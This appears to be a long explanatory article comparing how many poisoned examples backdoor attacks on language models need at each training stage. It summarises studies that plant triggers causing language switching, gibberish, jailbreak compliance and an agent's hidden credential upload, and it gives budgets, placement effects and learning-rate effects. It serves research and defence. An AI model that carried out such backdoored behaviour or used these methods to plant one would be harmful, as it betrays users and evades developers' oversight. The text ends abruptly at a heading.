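# How many poisoned examples an attack needs in pretraining, instruction tuning, preference data and fine-tuning

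## Training stages and how a poison budget is counted

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker plants examples in a machine-learning model's training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. Large language models are vulnerable because developers train them on far more text than anyone can read, and most of it comes from strangers. This text includes web pages, public code, chat logs, and answers written by contractors or other models.

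A language model is trained in several stages, on data sets that range from billions of documents down to about a thousand examples, and an attacker could poison any of them. The poison budget is the number of poisoned examples an attacker must insert to reach a stated success rate. For a fixed goal, which stage has the smallest poison budget? Late stages use smaller data sets that people have selected with some care, so poison there seems likely to be easy to plant but also easy to spot. Does a smaller data set make poison easier to find?

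### What one training example looks like

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The developer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Each training example is a document, such as a web page, a scientific paper or a file of code. The resulting model can continue a text plausibly, but it has not yet been trained to act as an assistant or to refuse requests.

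Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Each example is now a prompt paired with a good answer, such as a question about photosynthesis and a paragraph that answers it. The model still learns by predicting tokens, but usually only the answer's tokens count toward the training loss.

The next stage is preference training, where each example consists of a prompt, two answers and a label for the better one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model itself on these examples. Each update widens the gap in probability between the better and worse answers, measured relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. An older method first trains a separate reward model on the examples so that it can score any answer, then uses a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), to train the language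 model to write answers that score higher. Poisoned examples act directly on the language model in DPO, but in the older method they must first distort the reward model's scores, and those scores must then change what the language model learns during reinforcement learning.

Task-specific fine-tuning comes last. Often a customer does it to make a finished model do one job, such as sorting insurance claims. The examples are prompts with answers, as in instruction tuning. The main differences are who collects them and how few there are.

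Real recipes are more complicated than this. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, with the data released for every stage. The models go through two more stages between pretraining and instruction tuning, "midtraining" on higher-quality text and a shorter run on long documents. After DPO they go through reinforcement learning, but without the reward model used in the older route. Instead, a program checks the mathematics or runs the code, and another language model grades general chat. A training example in this stage is a prompt, often with a reference answer or test cases, and the model being trained writes the answers itself.

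Training stages also overlap in the kinds of data they use. The Olmo midtraining mix contains about 6 billion tokens of instruction data, so a poisoned prompt-and-answer pair in a public collection could enter a model well before instruction tuning starts. A poison budget for instruction data is therefore not quite the same as one for the instruction-tuning stage.

### A harmless backdoor

Many poisoning experiments plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a word, a string or a situation. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) use a harmless backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German when the trigger appears.

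Poison for this goal differs by stage. In pretraining, it is an English document that switches to German after the trigger, and in fine-tuning, it is an English question containing the trigger, paired with a German answer. Souly and colleagues ran both versions. In preference data, the equivalent would be a prompt containing the trigger and a pair of answers in which the German one is labeled "better". At every stage, the clean data are the examples the attacker did not touch.

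The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of prompts containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If the attack is meant to make the model switch to German, and it does so on 160 of 200 English prompts containing the trigger, the ASR is 80%. A backdoored model that also switched languages at random would be easy to notice, so Souly and colleagues report two further figures. Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger on which the model stays in English. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for prompts containing a string that resembles the trigger. A poison budget means little without the ASR, because an attack that reaches 95% with fifty examples is much stronger than one that reaches 30% with the same number.

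Some attack goals need a different measure of success. For a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish, the same researchers compare perplexity (roughly, how improbable a text's tokens are) with and without the trigger, and they count the attack as successful if the trigger raises perplexity by more than 50.

The choice of attack goal also limits which training stages one can compare. A jailbreak backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. A model in the middle of pretraining does not refuse and would continue harmful text even without a backdoor. A tester therefore has to measure the backdoor after instruction and safety training, which may have weakened it. A tester can measure a backdoor that causes an abrupt switch of language at any stage, because such a switch is always abnormal.

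The number of poisoned examples that achieves a harmless goal may not be enough for a harmful one. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, notes that earlier work found it harder to plant insecure code or a jailbreak than gibberish.

### Four ways to state the budget

The simplest way to count a poison budget is by the number of examples. This corresponds to the attacker's work, which is to write and place that many pages or pairs.

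Researchers have more often reported the share of the data set that is poisoned, measured in either examples or tokens. Readers can interpret a share only if they know which data set it refers to, and the two measures can differ a lot if the poisoned examples are longer or shorter than the rest.

The conversion between number, tokens and share is simple arithmetic, and worth doing once. Take 250 documents, which sufficed to plant the gibberish backdoor in every model size that Souly and colleagues pretrained. Their poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens:

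- 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens.
- The smallest model has 600 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). At 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for spending a fixed amount of computing power well, it needs 12 billion tokens. The poisoned share is 420,000 / 12 billion, or 0.0035%.
- The largest has 13 billion parameters and needs 260 billion tokens. The share is 420,000 / 260 billion, or 0.00016%.

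The same 250 documents are thus about twenty times smaller as a share of the second model's training data. An earlier pretraining study, which Souly and colleagues set out to improve on, assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data. At 1,680 tokens a document, that is about 7,100 documents for the 600-million-parameter model, about 155,000 for the 13-billion-parameter model, and about 3.5 million for the 5.93 trillion tokens of Olmo 3. Assuming a fixed share therefore implies that the attacker's workload grows with the model.

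The number of poisoned tokens matters separately from the number of poisoned documents, because the attacker chooses how long each document is. Anthropic points out that someone who can get one poisoned web page into the training data could make the page longer, which would add tokens but leave the document count at one. A very long page could also reach the model as several sequences, because in pretraining Ettinger and colleagues join documents end to end and cut the stream into sequences of 8,192 tokens.

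The last measure is the number of training steps that contain poison. At each step, the model processes a batch of examples, and the training software then adjusts the parameters once. Ten poisoned examples count as one poisoned step if they are all in the same batch, but as ten if each is in a different batch.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs seems to depend on how densely they are packed into training batches. Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, in batches of 1,024 sequences. They varied the proportion of poison within a poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth). With denser batches, the attack needed more poisoned examples to work. They hypothesize that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poison, and that dense packing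 uses more examples on each update. They expect that poison would rarely be so concentrated in a realistic attack.

In pretraining it would not be, but in a small data set it easily could. Some arithmetic on batch sizes shows the gap:

- The smaller Olmo 3 model, with 7 billion parameters, sees about 4 million tokens per pretraining step, so its pretraining takes roughly 1.5 million steps. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random, nearly every one falls in a step of its own.
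- The larger of the two main Olmo DPO sets has about 260,000 pairs, in batches of 128, which makes some 2,030 steps. There 250 random pairs would touch about 235 steps, more than a tenth of the stage.
- A fine-tuning set of 1,000 examples in batches of 32 gives only 32 steps. With 250 poisoned examples there would be about eight in every batch.

So an equal number of examples can mean very different exposure, and a comparison between stages that reports only the number leaves this out.

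For all four measures, the examples an attacker inserts are not always the examples the model sees. The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion web documents. Filters for spam, length, language and the like cut these to 38.7 billion, and removing exact and near duplicates left 9.7 billion. The team then dropped the bottom 40% by estimated quality within each topic and repeated the best pages up to about seven times. If an attacker posted 250 near-identical pages, one or none might survive. A single page that the quality classifier rated highly might reach the model seven times. In instruction tuning, the team goes through the data twice, so the model sees every example twice, poisoned or not. Experimenters usually put the poison straight into the finished training set, so their budgets count what has to reach the model. An attacker on the open web may have to insert a good deal more.

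### How large the data sets are now

The Olmo 3 figures are valuable because most developers publish little about their training data. Ettinger and colleagues make two main kinds of assistant from the same base model. Think reasons at length before it answers, and Instruct answers directly. The last column below shows what 250 poisoned examples would amount to at each stage. This conversion doesn't imply that 250 examples would be enough for an attack, or that an attack would need that many.

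| Stage in Olmo 3 | Examples | Tokens | 250 poisoned examples would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3.87 billion documents | 5.93 trillion | 1 in 15 million |
| Midtraining | 236 million documents | 100 billion | 1 in 940,000 |
| Long documents (7B model) | 80 million documents | 50 billion | 1 in 320,000 |
| Instruction tuning, Think (7B model) | 2.27 million prompts with answers | 45.4 billion | 1 in 9,100 |
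| Instruction tuning, Instruct (7B model) | 2.15 million prompts with answers | 3.4 billion | 1 in 8,600 |
| DPO, Think (32B model) | 200,000 pairs | not given | 1 in 800 |
| DPO, Instruct | 259,922 pairs | not given | 1 in 1,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, Think | 104,869 prompts | not given | 1 in 420 |
| Reinforcement learning, Instruct | 171,950 prompts | not given | 1 in 690 |

The two instruction-tuning sets have nearly the same number of examples, but the Think set has about thirteen times as many tokens because its answers include long chains of reasoning. A short poisoned answer would make up almost the same fraction of the examples in either set, but a far smaller fraction of the tokens in the Think set.

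Instruction data is small only compared with pretraining data. The Instruct set has more than two million examples, about 1,800 times fewer than the number of documents in the pretraining mix. Alpaca, a 2023 instruction set that Souly and colleagues use in one of their tests, has 52,000 examples, which is closer in size to the modest, hand-checked collection some readers may imagine.

Preference sets have stayed smaller because more pairs do not always improve the model. In the Olmo experiments, adding preference pairs improved performance up to a point and then reduced it, so the team tunes the size of the set. Most of the answers in these pairs come from other language models, with a large model supplying the better answer and a much weaker one the worse. People curate these sets by designing a pipeline and filters, and may not read the pairs themselves.

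At one minute per example, one person would need about 36,000 hours to read every example in the Instruct instruction-tuning set, or some eighteen years of full-time work. The Instruct DPO set would take a little over two years. Nobody could read the Think instruction-tuning set at that pace, since its examples average 10,000 tokens or more. A customer's fine-tuning set of 1,000 short examples would take about two working days.

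## Pretraining and fine-tuning attacked with the same goal

Most poisoning studies attack a single training stage, so comparing how many poisoned examples two stages need usually means comparing studies that differ in goal, model and measure of success. Souly and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison. They planted a gibberish backdoor in pretraining, then a language-switching backdoor in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

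### Gibberish in 72 pretraining runs

For the gibberish experiments, the researchers trained 72 models from scratch. They used four sizes (600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters) and gave each about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models also got more clean data. To see whether the amount of clean data mattered by itself, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. For each of the resulting eight combinations of model size and data, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text, and they ran each setup with three random seeds.

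In the test, each model continued 300 excerpts of ordinary text, once with the trigger added and once without. With 100 poisoned documents, no model reliably produced gibberish. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, well above the rise of 50 that counts as a successful attack.

These end results only place the number of poisoned documents needed between 100 and 250. The researchers also tested the models throughout training, and the curves Anthropic published narrow the range a little. The 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models began to produce gibberish after processing roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The 2-billion model took 100 to 200, and the 600-million model 150 to 250. With 250 poisoned documents in the training data, the smallest model did not start producing gibberish until about three quarters of the way through training, and its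 perplexity rose by only about 240, roughly half the rise in the larger models. So 250 documents is just enough for the smallest model, and the larger ones seem to need slightly fewer.

The distance between poisoned documents also seems to matter little. One of the 250 documents appeared about every 24 million tokens in the runs with the least clean data (6 billion tokens), and about every billion tokens in the runs of the 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model did not need more poisoned documents, as it should have if the backdoor faded quickly between them.

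Comparing the largest model with the smallest is complicated because the largest had both more clean data, which might weaken a backdoor, and more parameters, which tend to let a model learn from fewer examples. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that both effects could be at work. The runs on half and double the data help separate them because they change the amount of clean data but not the model size. In both of the smaller models, gibberish appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents regardless of the amount of clean data. This is good evidence that the number needed depends little on clean data over a fourfold range. Over the full range, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, the results only show that 250 documents are enough when model and data grow together.

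Some developers train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trains on about 850, while the highest ratio in these runs was 40. It is unclear whether 250 poisoned documents would still be enough for a small model trained on that much clean data, though the runs at half and double the 20-token ratio showed no sign of a sharp rise in the number needed.

### Why the shared goal was German

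An attacker who wants gibberish only has to disrupt the model's output. For the next experiments, Souly and colleagues wanted a backdoor that pushes the output in a particular direction. A jailbreak backdoor would have been the natural choice, and they did plant one in fine-tuning, but they could not have measured its effect in pretraining.

Before safety training, harmful completions are normal behaviour, so the researchers could have tested for the backdoor only after finishing each pretraining run and the later training. Apart from the cost, this would have given them one result at the end, without showing how many poisoned examples the model had processed when the backdoor formed. If the test had found no backdoor, they couldn't have told whether the poison had failed to create one or safety training had removed it.

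A switch to German can be detected at any training step and is easy to score objectively. It also depends little on the model's capability, whereas a more capable model may get a higher harmfulness score, and so look more thoroughly poisoned, because it writes more detailed harmful answers.

### German in pretraining

Pretraining a new model for each setting would have been expensive, so the researchers used Pythia's published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. The checkpoints include the state of the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the parameters), so anyone can resume training almost exactly where it stopped. The original run had 143,000 steps, with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens in each batch. In each poisoned sequence, 300 tokens of German followed the trigger.

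One set of runs resumed training from the halfway point for 300 steps, with the poisoned share of the data ranging from 0.1% to 5%, or about 300 to 15,000 sequences. Runs with different shares had similar ASRs once they had processed the same number of poisoned sequences, even though those with lower shares had processed far more clean text by then. This matches the result for the gibberish attack, which had a different goal and used a different family of models.

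How often a poisoned batch came made no difference either, but denser batches raised the number of poisoned sequences the attack needed. Going from 10% to 50% poison puts five times as many poisoned sequences into each batch, yet it only slightly reduced the number of steps before the attack worked, so the attack must have needed several times as many poisoned sequences. Souly and colleagues nevertheless say that everything except the number of poisoned samples has a "minimal effect" on success. That may be fair for an attacker on the open web, but it is a less safe assumption for small data sets.

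The clearest figure for how many poisoned sequences a pretraining attack needs comes from a more extreme experiment, in which the researchers trained Pythia checkpoints from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 on ten batches made up entirely of poison. All three reached a high attack success rate after four batches, or 4,096 poisoned sequences. Based on the batch size, the earliest checkpoint had already processed about 73 billion tokens of clean text and the latest about 298 billion, so a fourfold difference in earlier clean data did not visibly change the number of poisoned sequences needed.

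This test differs slightly from the others because all the clean data came before the poison, rather than being mixed in with it. The concentrated poison also made the backdoor less precise. The models stayed in English when there was no trigger, but they sometimes switched to German for strings that only resembled the trigger.

### German in fine-tuning

For fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, an older chat model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They drew English questions and answers from a pool of 125,000 and built training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The model itself translated the answers for the poisoned examples into German, so the text was close to what it would write anyway. They set the batch size to one, so the parameters changed after every example, and went through the data once.

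At all three sizes, the ASR passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest training set and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. A defender who inferred from tests on 1,000 examples that the attack needs at least 5% poison would overestimate the minimum for the largest set by a factor of a hundred.

The range from 50 to 90 is wide and rests on few runs. The researchers ran most settings twice, with a third run for some of the counts where results varied most. At 100,000 examples, where each run cost more, they ran most settings only once. A modest rise in the budget between 1,000 and 100,000 examples could easily go unnoticed in that range, and the formula they later fitted to these results does include a very slow rise. But a rise in proportion to the data would have been clear, since it would have taken the budget from around 50 to around 5,000.

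The learning rate affected the number of poisoned examples needed much more than the amount of clean data did. It sets how far the parameters move at each update, and customers of OpenAI's service could adjust it with a multiplier. The results above used a multiplier of 2. On sets of 1,000 examples, the attack needed 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% with a multiplier of 1, but only 20 with a multiplier of 16. That is a 4.5-fold difference, whereas a hundredfold increase in clean data barely changed the number needed. An attacker who supplies a few examples to someone else's data set would normally neither know nor control the multiplier.

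### Putting the two budgets side by side

| | Pretraining | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters, partly trained | GPT-3.5-turbo, a finished assistant |
| Poisoned examples | about 4,100 | 50 to 90 |
| Success measure | high ASR at all three checkpoints | ASR above 80% |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 1 |
| Training steps containing poison | 4 | 50 to 90 |
| Placement of the poison | four full batches in a row | scattered at random |
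| Clean data | 35,000 to 142,000 batches, all before the poison | roughly 900 to 100,000 examples, mixed with the poison |
| Learning rate | lowest value in Pythia's original schedule | multiplier of 2 on a base rate that OpenAI does not publish |
| One poisoned example | 2,048 tokens of text, 300 of them German | a question with a German answer |

An attack with the same goal appears to need about 45 to 80 times fewer poisoned examples in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Counted in training steps, however, it appears to need less than a tenth as many in pretraining as in fine-tuning. Because the direction of the difference depends on the unit, the comparison is weak evidence about which stage is easier to poison.

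The figure of 4,100 is best read as an upper limit. The experiment measured in whole batches of 1,024 sequences, so it could not have detected a budget of 300. The density results also suggest that many of those sequences were redundant, and that fewer would have been enough if the researchers had spread them over more steps. Four sequences in four batches would probably be too few, since each would contribute only about a thousandth of its batch's update. The gibberish runs needed only a couple of hundred scattered documents, so a scattered German backdoor might need hundreds too. That is a guess based on a different goal, and Souly and colleagues did not report a budget for the German backdoor that could replace the 4,100.

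The fine-tuning attack probably needed fewer poisoned examples because its batch size was one. Each poisoned example determined an entire update, with no clean examples in the same step to counteract it. The same researchers used batches of 32 in their jailbreak experiments on another model, but they did not repeat the German experiment with that batch size, so the size of this effect is unknown.

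The learning rates are hard to compare because OpenAI does not publish its base rate. Souly and colleagues reran the Pythia checkpoints at their original, higher learning rates, and the attack needed roughly the same number of poisoned batches, though results were noisier at the earliest checkpoint. This might mean that the learning rate matters less in pretraining, or that counting in whole batches is too coarse to detect an effect like the one in fine-tuning.

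The models also differ. GPT-3.5-turbo could already answer questions in German, as its translations show, so fine-tuning only had to teach it when to do so. It had also learned to treat a prompt as something to answer, which gives the trigger an obvious role. Pythia had to learn to break off in the middle of an English document and continue in German. A fair test would scatter the same poison through one model's pretraining and, separately, through its fine-tuning, with similar batch sizes and learning rates, and count how many examples each needed to pass 80%. Without such a test, the table does not show whether fine-tuning inherently takes fewer poisoned examples than pretraining.

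### What "near-constant" means

The claim in the study's title applies within a single training stage. For a given goal, model and training setup, adding clean data does not noticeably raise the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs. The evidence covers 6 billion to 260 billion tokens in pretraining and 1,000 to 100,000 examples in fine-tuning. One stage could still need fifty times as many poisoned examples as another.

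The number 250 is just the count that worked for one goal when the researchers tried 100, 250 and 500. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a 2026 commentary, likewise cautions that gibberish in models of up to 13 billion parameters does not prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data.

The within-stage result means that cutting a fine-tuning set from 100,000 examples to 1,000 does not noticeably reduce the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs, which is still 50 to 90. Those examples make up a much larger share of the smaller set, so they should be easier to find for anyone who reads through it.

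### Tests of the claim in 2026

In the closest thing to an independent replication, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (*SilentCall*, 2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to act as a software agent that issues commands. When the system date fell in a chosen year, their backdoor made the agent add a hidden command that uploaded the user's credentials. Across 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and, separately, the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if the ASR was at least 90%.

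No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, whatever the amount of clean data, and 750 failed even when they made up 49% of the training set. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, but showed no steady trend as their share of the training set increased. This supports the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments.

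Near the threshold, success depended heavily on the random seed. In one setting, four runs that differed only in their seed ended with ASRs from 23% to 99.7%, though their training losses were almost identical. A poison budget is therefore better understood as the number of examples that gives some probability of success, and the many budgets based on one or two runs could be off by a fair margin.

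Other fine-tuning attacks need far fewer examples. In a single-seed test from *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), ten poisoned examples gave an ASR of 1.7% and 25 gave 100%. LoRA, which Pallakonda and colleagues also used, reduces the computation needed for fine-tuning by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. Attacks in these two studies needed from about 25 to about 1,000 examples, a 40-fold difference that is nearly as large as the gap between pretraining and fine-tuning in the table. Differences in goal and setup, rather than in training stage, could therefore account for most of that gap.

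In pretraining, a harder goal raised the budget by much more. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, whose authors include two from the 2025 study, tried to make a command-line agent run an attacker's command. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then gave them clean instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. They tested each prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if the agent issued the command even once, which is a generous measure. After all this training, they found:

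- 250 poisoned documents gave 0% success at every model size.
- 2,500 gave at most 1.4%.
- 50,000 gave between 0.6% and 20.8%, depending on the model.
- About 500,000, or 0.1% of a 100-billion-token data set, gave the 4-billion model 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string and 92.7% when it was a type of file path that could turn up in a user's request.

The runs with 50,000 documents or fewer each used a single seed, and the results are noisy. The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8% with 50,000 documents, but averaged 4.0% over three seeds with ten times as many in a larger data set. The figures are too rough to show whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as clean data grows, but they do show that the number needed to make a model produce gibberish is a poor guide to the number needed to attack an agent that runs commands.

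It is also unclear why 250 documents failed. A base model has not learned the chat format that the test relies on, so Hu and colleagues had to look for the backdoor after later training, and a backdoor learned in pretraining may have weakened by then. The same difficulty kept Souly and colleagues from using a jailbreak in pretraining. Their gibberish experiment avoids this problem but doesn't include any later training.

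In the main experiments by Hu and colleagues, every model trained on the same amount of text with the same poisoned share, so only model size varied. Larger models were easier to poison. With the file-path trigger, success rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as the models grew. If the same holds for gibberish, the budget in the 2025 study's 72 gibberish runs could have stayed constant partly because the larger models' greater vulnerability offset the effect of more clean data.

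### When clean data does matter

Other work from 2026 found that clean data can change the outcome a good deal, in either direction. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on ordinary-looking answers from a model instructed to love a particular target, such as Catholicism. The main version of the attack has no trigger. It worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, both of which are 40% poisoned. *Phantom Transfer* explicitly contrasts this with the 2025 result.

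The lack of a trigger may explain the difference. If the attacker wants a model to favour something all the time, clean examples train it to answer the same kinds of prompts without that preference, which directly counteracts the poison. In a backdoor attack, the clean examples don't contain the trigger, so the model can learn to behave normally on them and still switch to German when the trigger appears. On this view, the number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant for backdoors, but not necessarily for other kinds of poisoning.

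Even when an attack uses a trigger, the clean data can affect the result. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) also planted a backdoor that makes a model answer in German, but their poison contained no German. They told a copy of the model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for prompts containing a certain name. Then they fine-tuned the original model on those lists. The attack relies on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even when the output has nothing to do with the trait.

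With 5,000 poisoned lists and no clean data, the model never answered in German. With 100,000 clean lists added, it answered in German on 72% of prompts containing the name and on none of the others. Training for just as long on the poison alone still gave 0%, so the extra training steps did not cause the increase. Twenty times as much poison without clean data gave at most 4%. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, success peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned, and fell to zero when all of it was.

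Clarke and colleagues propose that the clean examples help by providing contrast. If every training example contains both the number task and the name, nothing in the data indicates which of them goes with German, and training tends to attach the trait to the task. Clean examples of the same task without the name show that the name makes the difference. The researchers still found that the attack needs some minimum number of poisoned examples, but a poison budget measured without suitable clean data can be far too high.

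In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda and colleagues found a milder version of the same effect. Clean data kept the backdoor tied to its trigger but did not stop it from forming. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successfully backdoored models issued the hidden command on no more than 2% of ordinary prompts. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed at or below 2%. An attacker poisoning a very small data set could therefore have enough poison to plant the behaviour but too little clean data to keep it hidden.

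The GPT-3.5-turbo experiments could not have shown either effect. Even the smallest training set had more than 800 clean questions and answers in the same format as the poison, so the model always had plenty of clean examples to contrast with the poison. The finding that more clean data made little difference applies to data sets that already have enough of it.

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much worse a poisoned model became at predicting clean text, and found that this general damage grew as a power of the poisoned share. They used larger shares than backdoor studies do, so extending their curve down to 250 documents is speculative. If the pattern does hold there, a fixed number of poisoned documents does less damage to the model's general quality as the clean data grows, while the backdoor works as well as before. A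 developer who watches only for a drop in overall performance would then be less likely to notice the attack in a larger training run.

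## Experiments on instruction data and task-specific fine-tuning

The German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo took 50 to 90 poisoned examples, but switching languages is harmless and the model could already do it. Someone who poisons supervised fine-tuning data may instead want a model that favours a product, answers harmful requests or lets attacks through a security filter. The number of poisoned examples needed for such goals varies widely, and the size of the training set explains little of the variation. The content of each poisoned example, and how often the model trains on it, seem to matter more.

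### A name that makes any text look positive

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tried to change how a model judges any text that mentions a chosen phrase. They fine-tuned T5, an older open model family from Google, on about 500 examples from each of ten data sets for rating sentiment or spotting toxic comments, and poisoned five of the ten. In most runs the phrase was "James Bond", and each poisoned example was a negative text that contained the name but had a positive label. They then inserted the name into negative texts from thirteen other tasks and counted how many the model labelled positive.

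With 100 poisoned examples, or about 2% of the training set, the 3-billion-parameter model got 92.8% of these texts wrong. The main experiments made the phrase positive, although the paper's abstract describes it as becoming negative. The attack that made it negative reached 81%.

Wrong labels are easy for a careful reader to notice, so Wan and colleagues also tested poisoned examples with correct labels. 100 of these gave 55.6%, 200 gave 71.6% and 400 gave 77.6%. Even 400 had less effect than 100 wrongly labelled examples.

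The figure of 100 also depends on the length of training and the learning rate. The model went through the data ten times. After two passes, the success rate was 21.4%, and after ten passes at a tenth of the learning rate, it was 29.9%.

Wan and colleagues also tried to make the model fail at any task when the phrase appeared. They used 756 training tasks and 756 poisoned examples, and varied how many of the tasks contained them. When all the poisoned examples were in two tasks, the phrase lowered scores on unseen tasks by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1 points in a clean model. When the same number were spread over 36 tasks, the drop was 43 to 46 points. An attacker who wants to affect a broad assistant across many tasks therefore needs poisoned examples from a variety of tasks, as well as enough of them.

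### Jailbreak backdoors

Souly and colleagues planted a jailbreak backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta. Their training sets contained ordinary instructions with helpful answers, harmful questions with refusals, and poisoned examples that paired a harmful question and the trigger with a harmful answer. They trained for one pass over the data in batches of 32 and plotted the median of five runs for each setting.

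Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack success rate at a given number of poisoned examples. One model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all of those that didn't. It also refused 93% of requests with a string that only resembled the trigger. So 100 poisoned examples are enough for this attack, though the minimum may be lower.

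The number of ordinary instructions in the clean data grew a hundredfold, but the number of refusals always equalled the number of poisoned examples. Refusals are the clean examples most similar to the poison, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer had 10,000 of them and an attacker had only 100 poisoned examples. If the developer's data had no refusals, the attacker might have to supply them too to keep the backdoor hidden, which would double the number of examples to insert.

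The training mix also only roughly resembles what a company would use. Fine-tuning on 1,000 unpoisoned examples cut Llama's score on a set of easy science questions from 95% to 50%, partly because the model often failed to answer with the letter of an option.

GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama for the same jailbreak. Souly and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was the learning rate, the training method or the size of the model, because they lacked details of OpenAI's service. In Llama, a lower learning rate raised the number of poisoned examples needed.

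### Poison at the start or the end

In these runs, Souly and colleagues scattered the poison at random through the data. They also tried putting all of it, with the matching refusals, before or after the ordinary instructions. Scattered poison worked best. When the poison came at the end of training, 100 or more poisoned examples worked well, but 20 did not work at all. When it came at the start, 20 were enough to leave a backdoor that survived the clean training afterward.

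This is surprising because clean training after the poison should weaken a backdoor, and poison at the end is followed by none. The researchers infer that the earlier clean training made the model harder to poison with so few examples. This is supported by their finding that an attack at the end needed fewer poisoned examples after about 1,000 clean instructions than after about 10,000. They say they have no good explanation. They also describe poison at the start as "mostly ineffective" in the same set of experiments, so the backdoor from 20 examples was probably weak.

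The result limits the claim that clean data hardly matters to cases where the clean and poisoned examples are mixed. The more clean data the model saw before the poison, the more poisoned examples the attack needed. Enough clean data after the poison removed the backdoor, and the ASR fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples however much poison the model had seen. The Pythia pretraining experiment showed no such effect of earlier clean data, but it counted in whole batches, which was too coarse to rule one out.

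Developers usually shuffle a fine-tuning set, which scatters any poison in it. They also often lower the learning rate during training. When Souly and colleagues lowered it steadily until training ended, scattered poison worked about as well as it did without the decrease, but poison at the end of training had little effect because the last updates were small.

### A jailbreak without harmful answers

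Anyone who screened the data would easily notice the harmful answers in those poisoned examples. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) instead used poisoned examples that each contained a harmful question with a one-word trigger and only the word "Sure" as the answer. As in the previous experiment, they added an equal number of harmful questions with refusals. They fine-tuned two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, for one pass over sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, and tested each on 100 harmful questions that the original model had refused.

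As the number of poisoned examples increased from 20 to 50, the share of triggered answers that began with "Sure" rose to nearly 100%. With more than about 50 poisoned examples, the Llama models went on to write harmful content in 60% to 80% of cases, although the fine-tuning data contained no harmful answers. Without the trigger, the smaller model's rate of harmful answers stayed below 15%. The threshold was about the same for both models and all training set sizes.

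Tan and colleagues describe the poisoned share as below 1%. That is true of the larger sets, such as one of 10,000 examples, where 50 poisoned examples make up 0.5%, but in a set of 1,000 they make up 5%.

GPT-3.5-turbo also learned to answer "Sure" after about 50 poisoned examples, but it ended its response there. Its rate of harmful answers stayed near zero with up to 400 poisoned examples, in training sets of 1,000 and 2,500. About 50 examples are therefore enough to teach the one-word answer, but whether a harmful answer follows depends on the model. Souly and colleagues did jailbreak GPT-3.5-turbo with poison that contained harmful answers, so leaving these out may make the poison harder to spot but useless against some models.

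Tan and colleagues then removed every harmful question from the training data and attached the trigger to harmless ones. The models now needed about 150 poisoned examples to learn the one-word answer reliably, three times as many as before. The attack was also much less effective. The smaller Llama model gave harmful answers to about 20% of harmful questions with the trigger, compared with 5% without it.

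### Ten poisoned examples in a thousand

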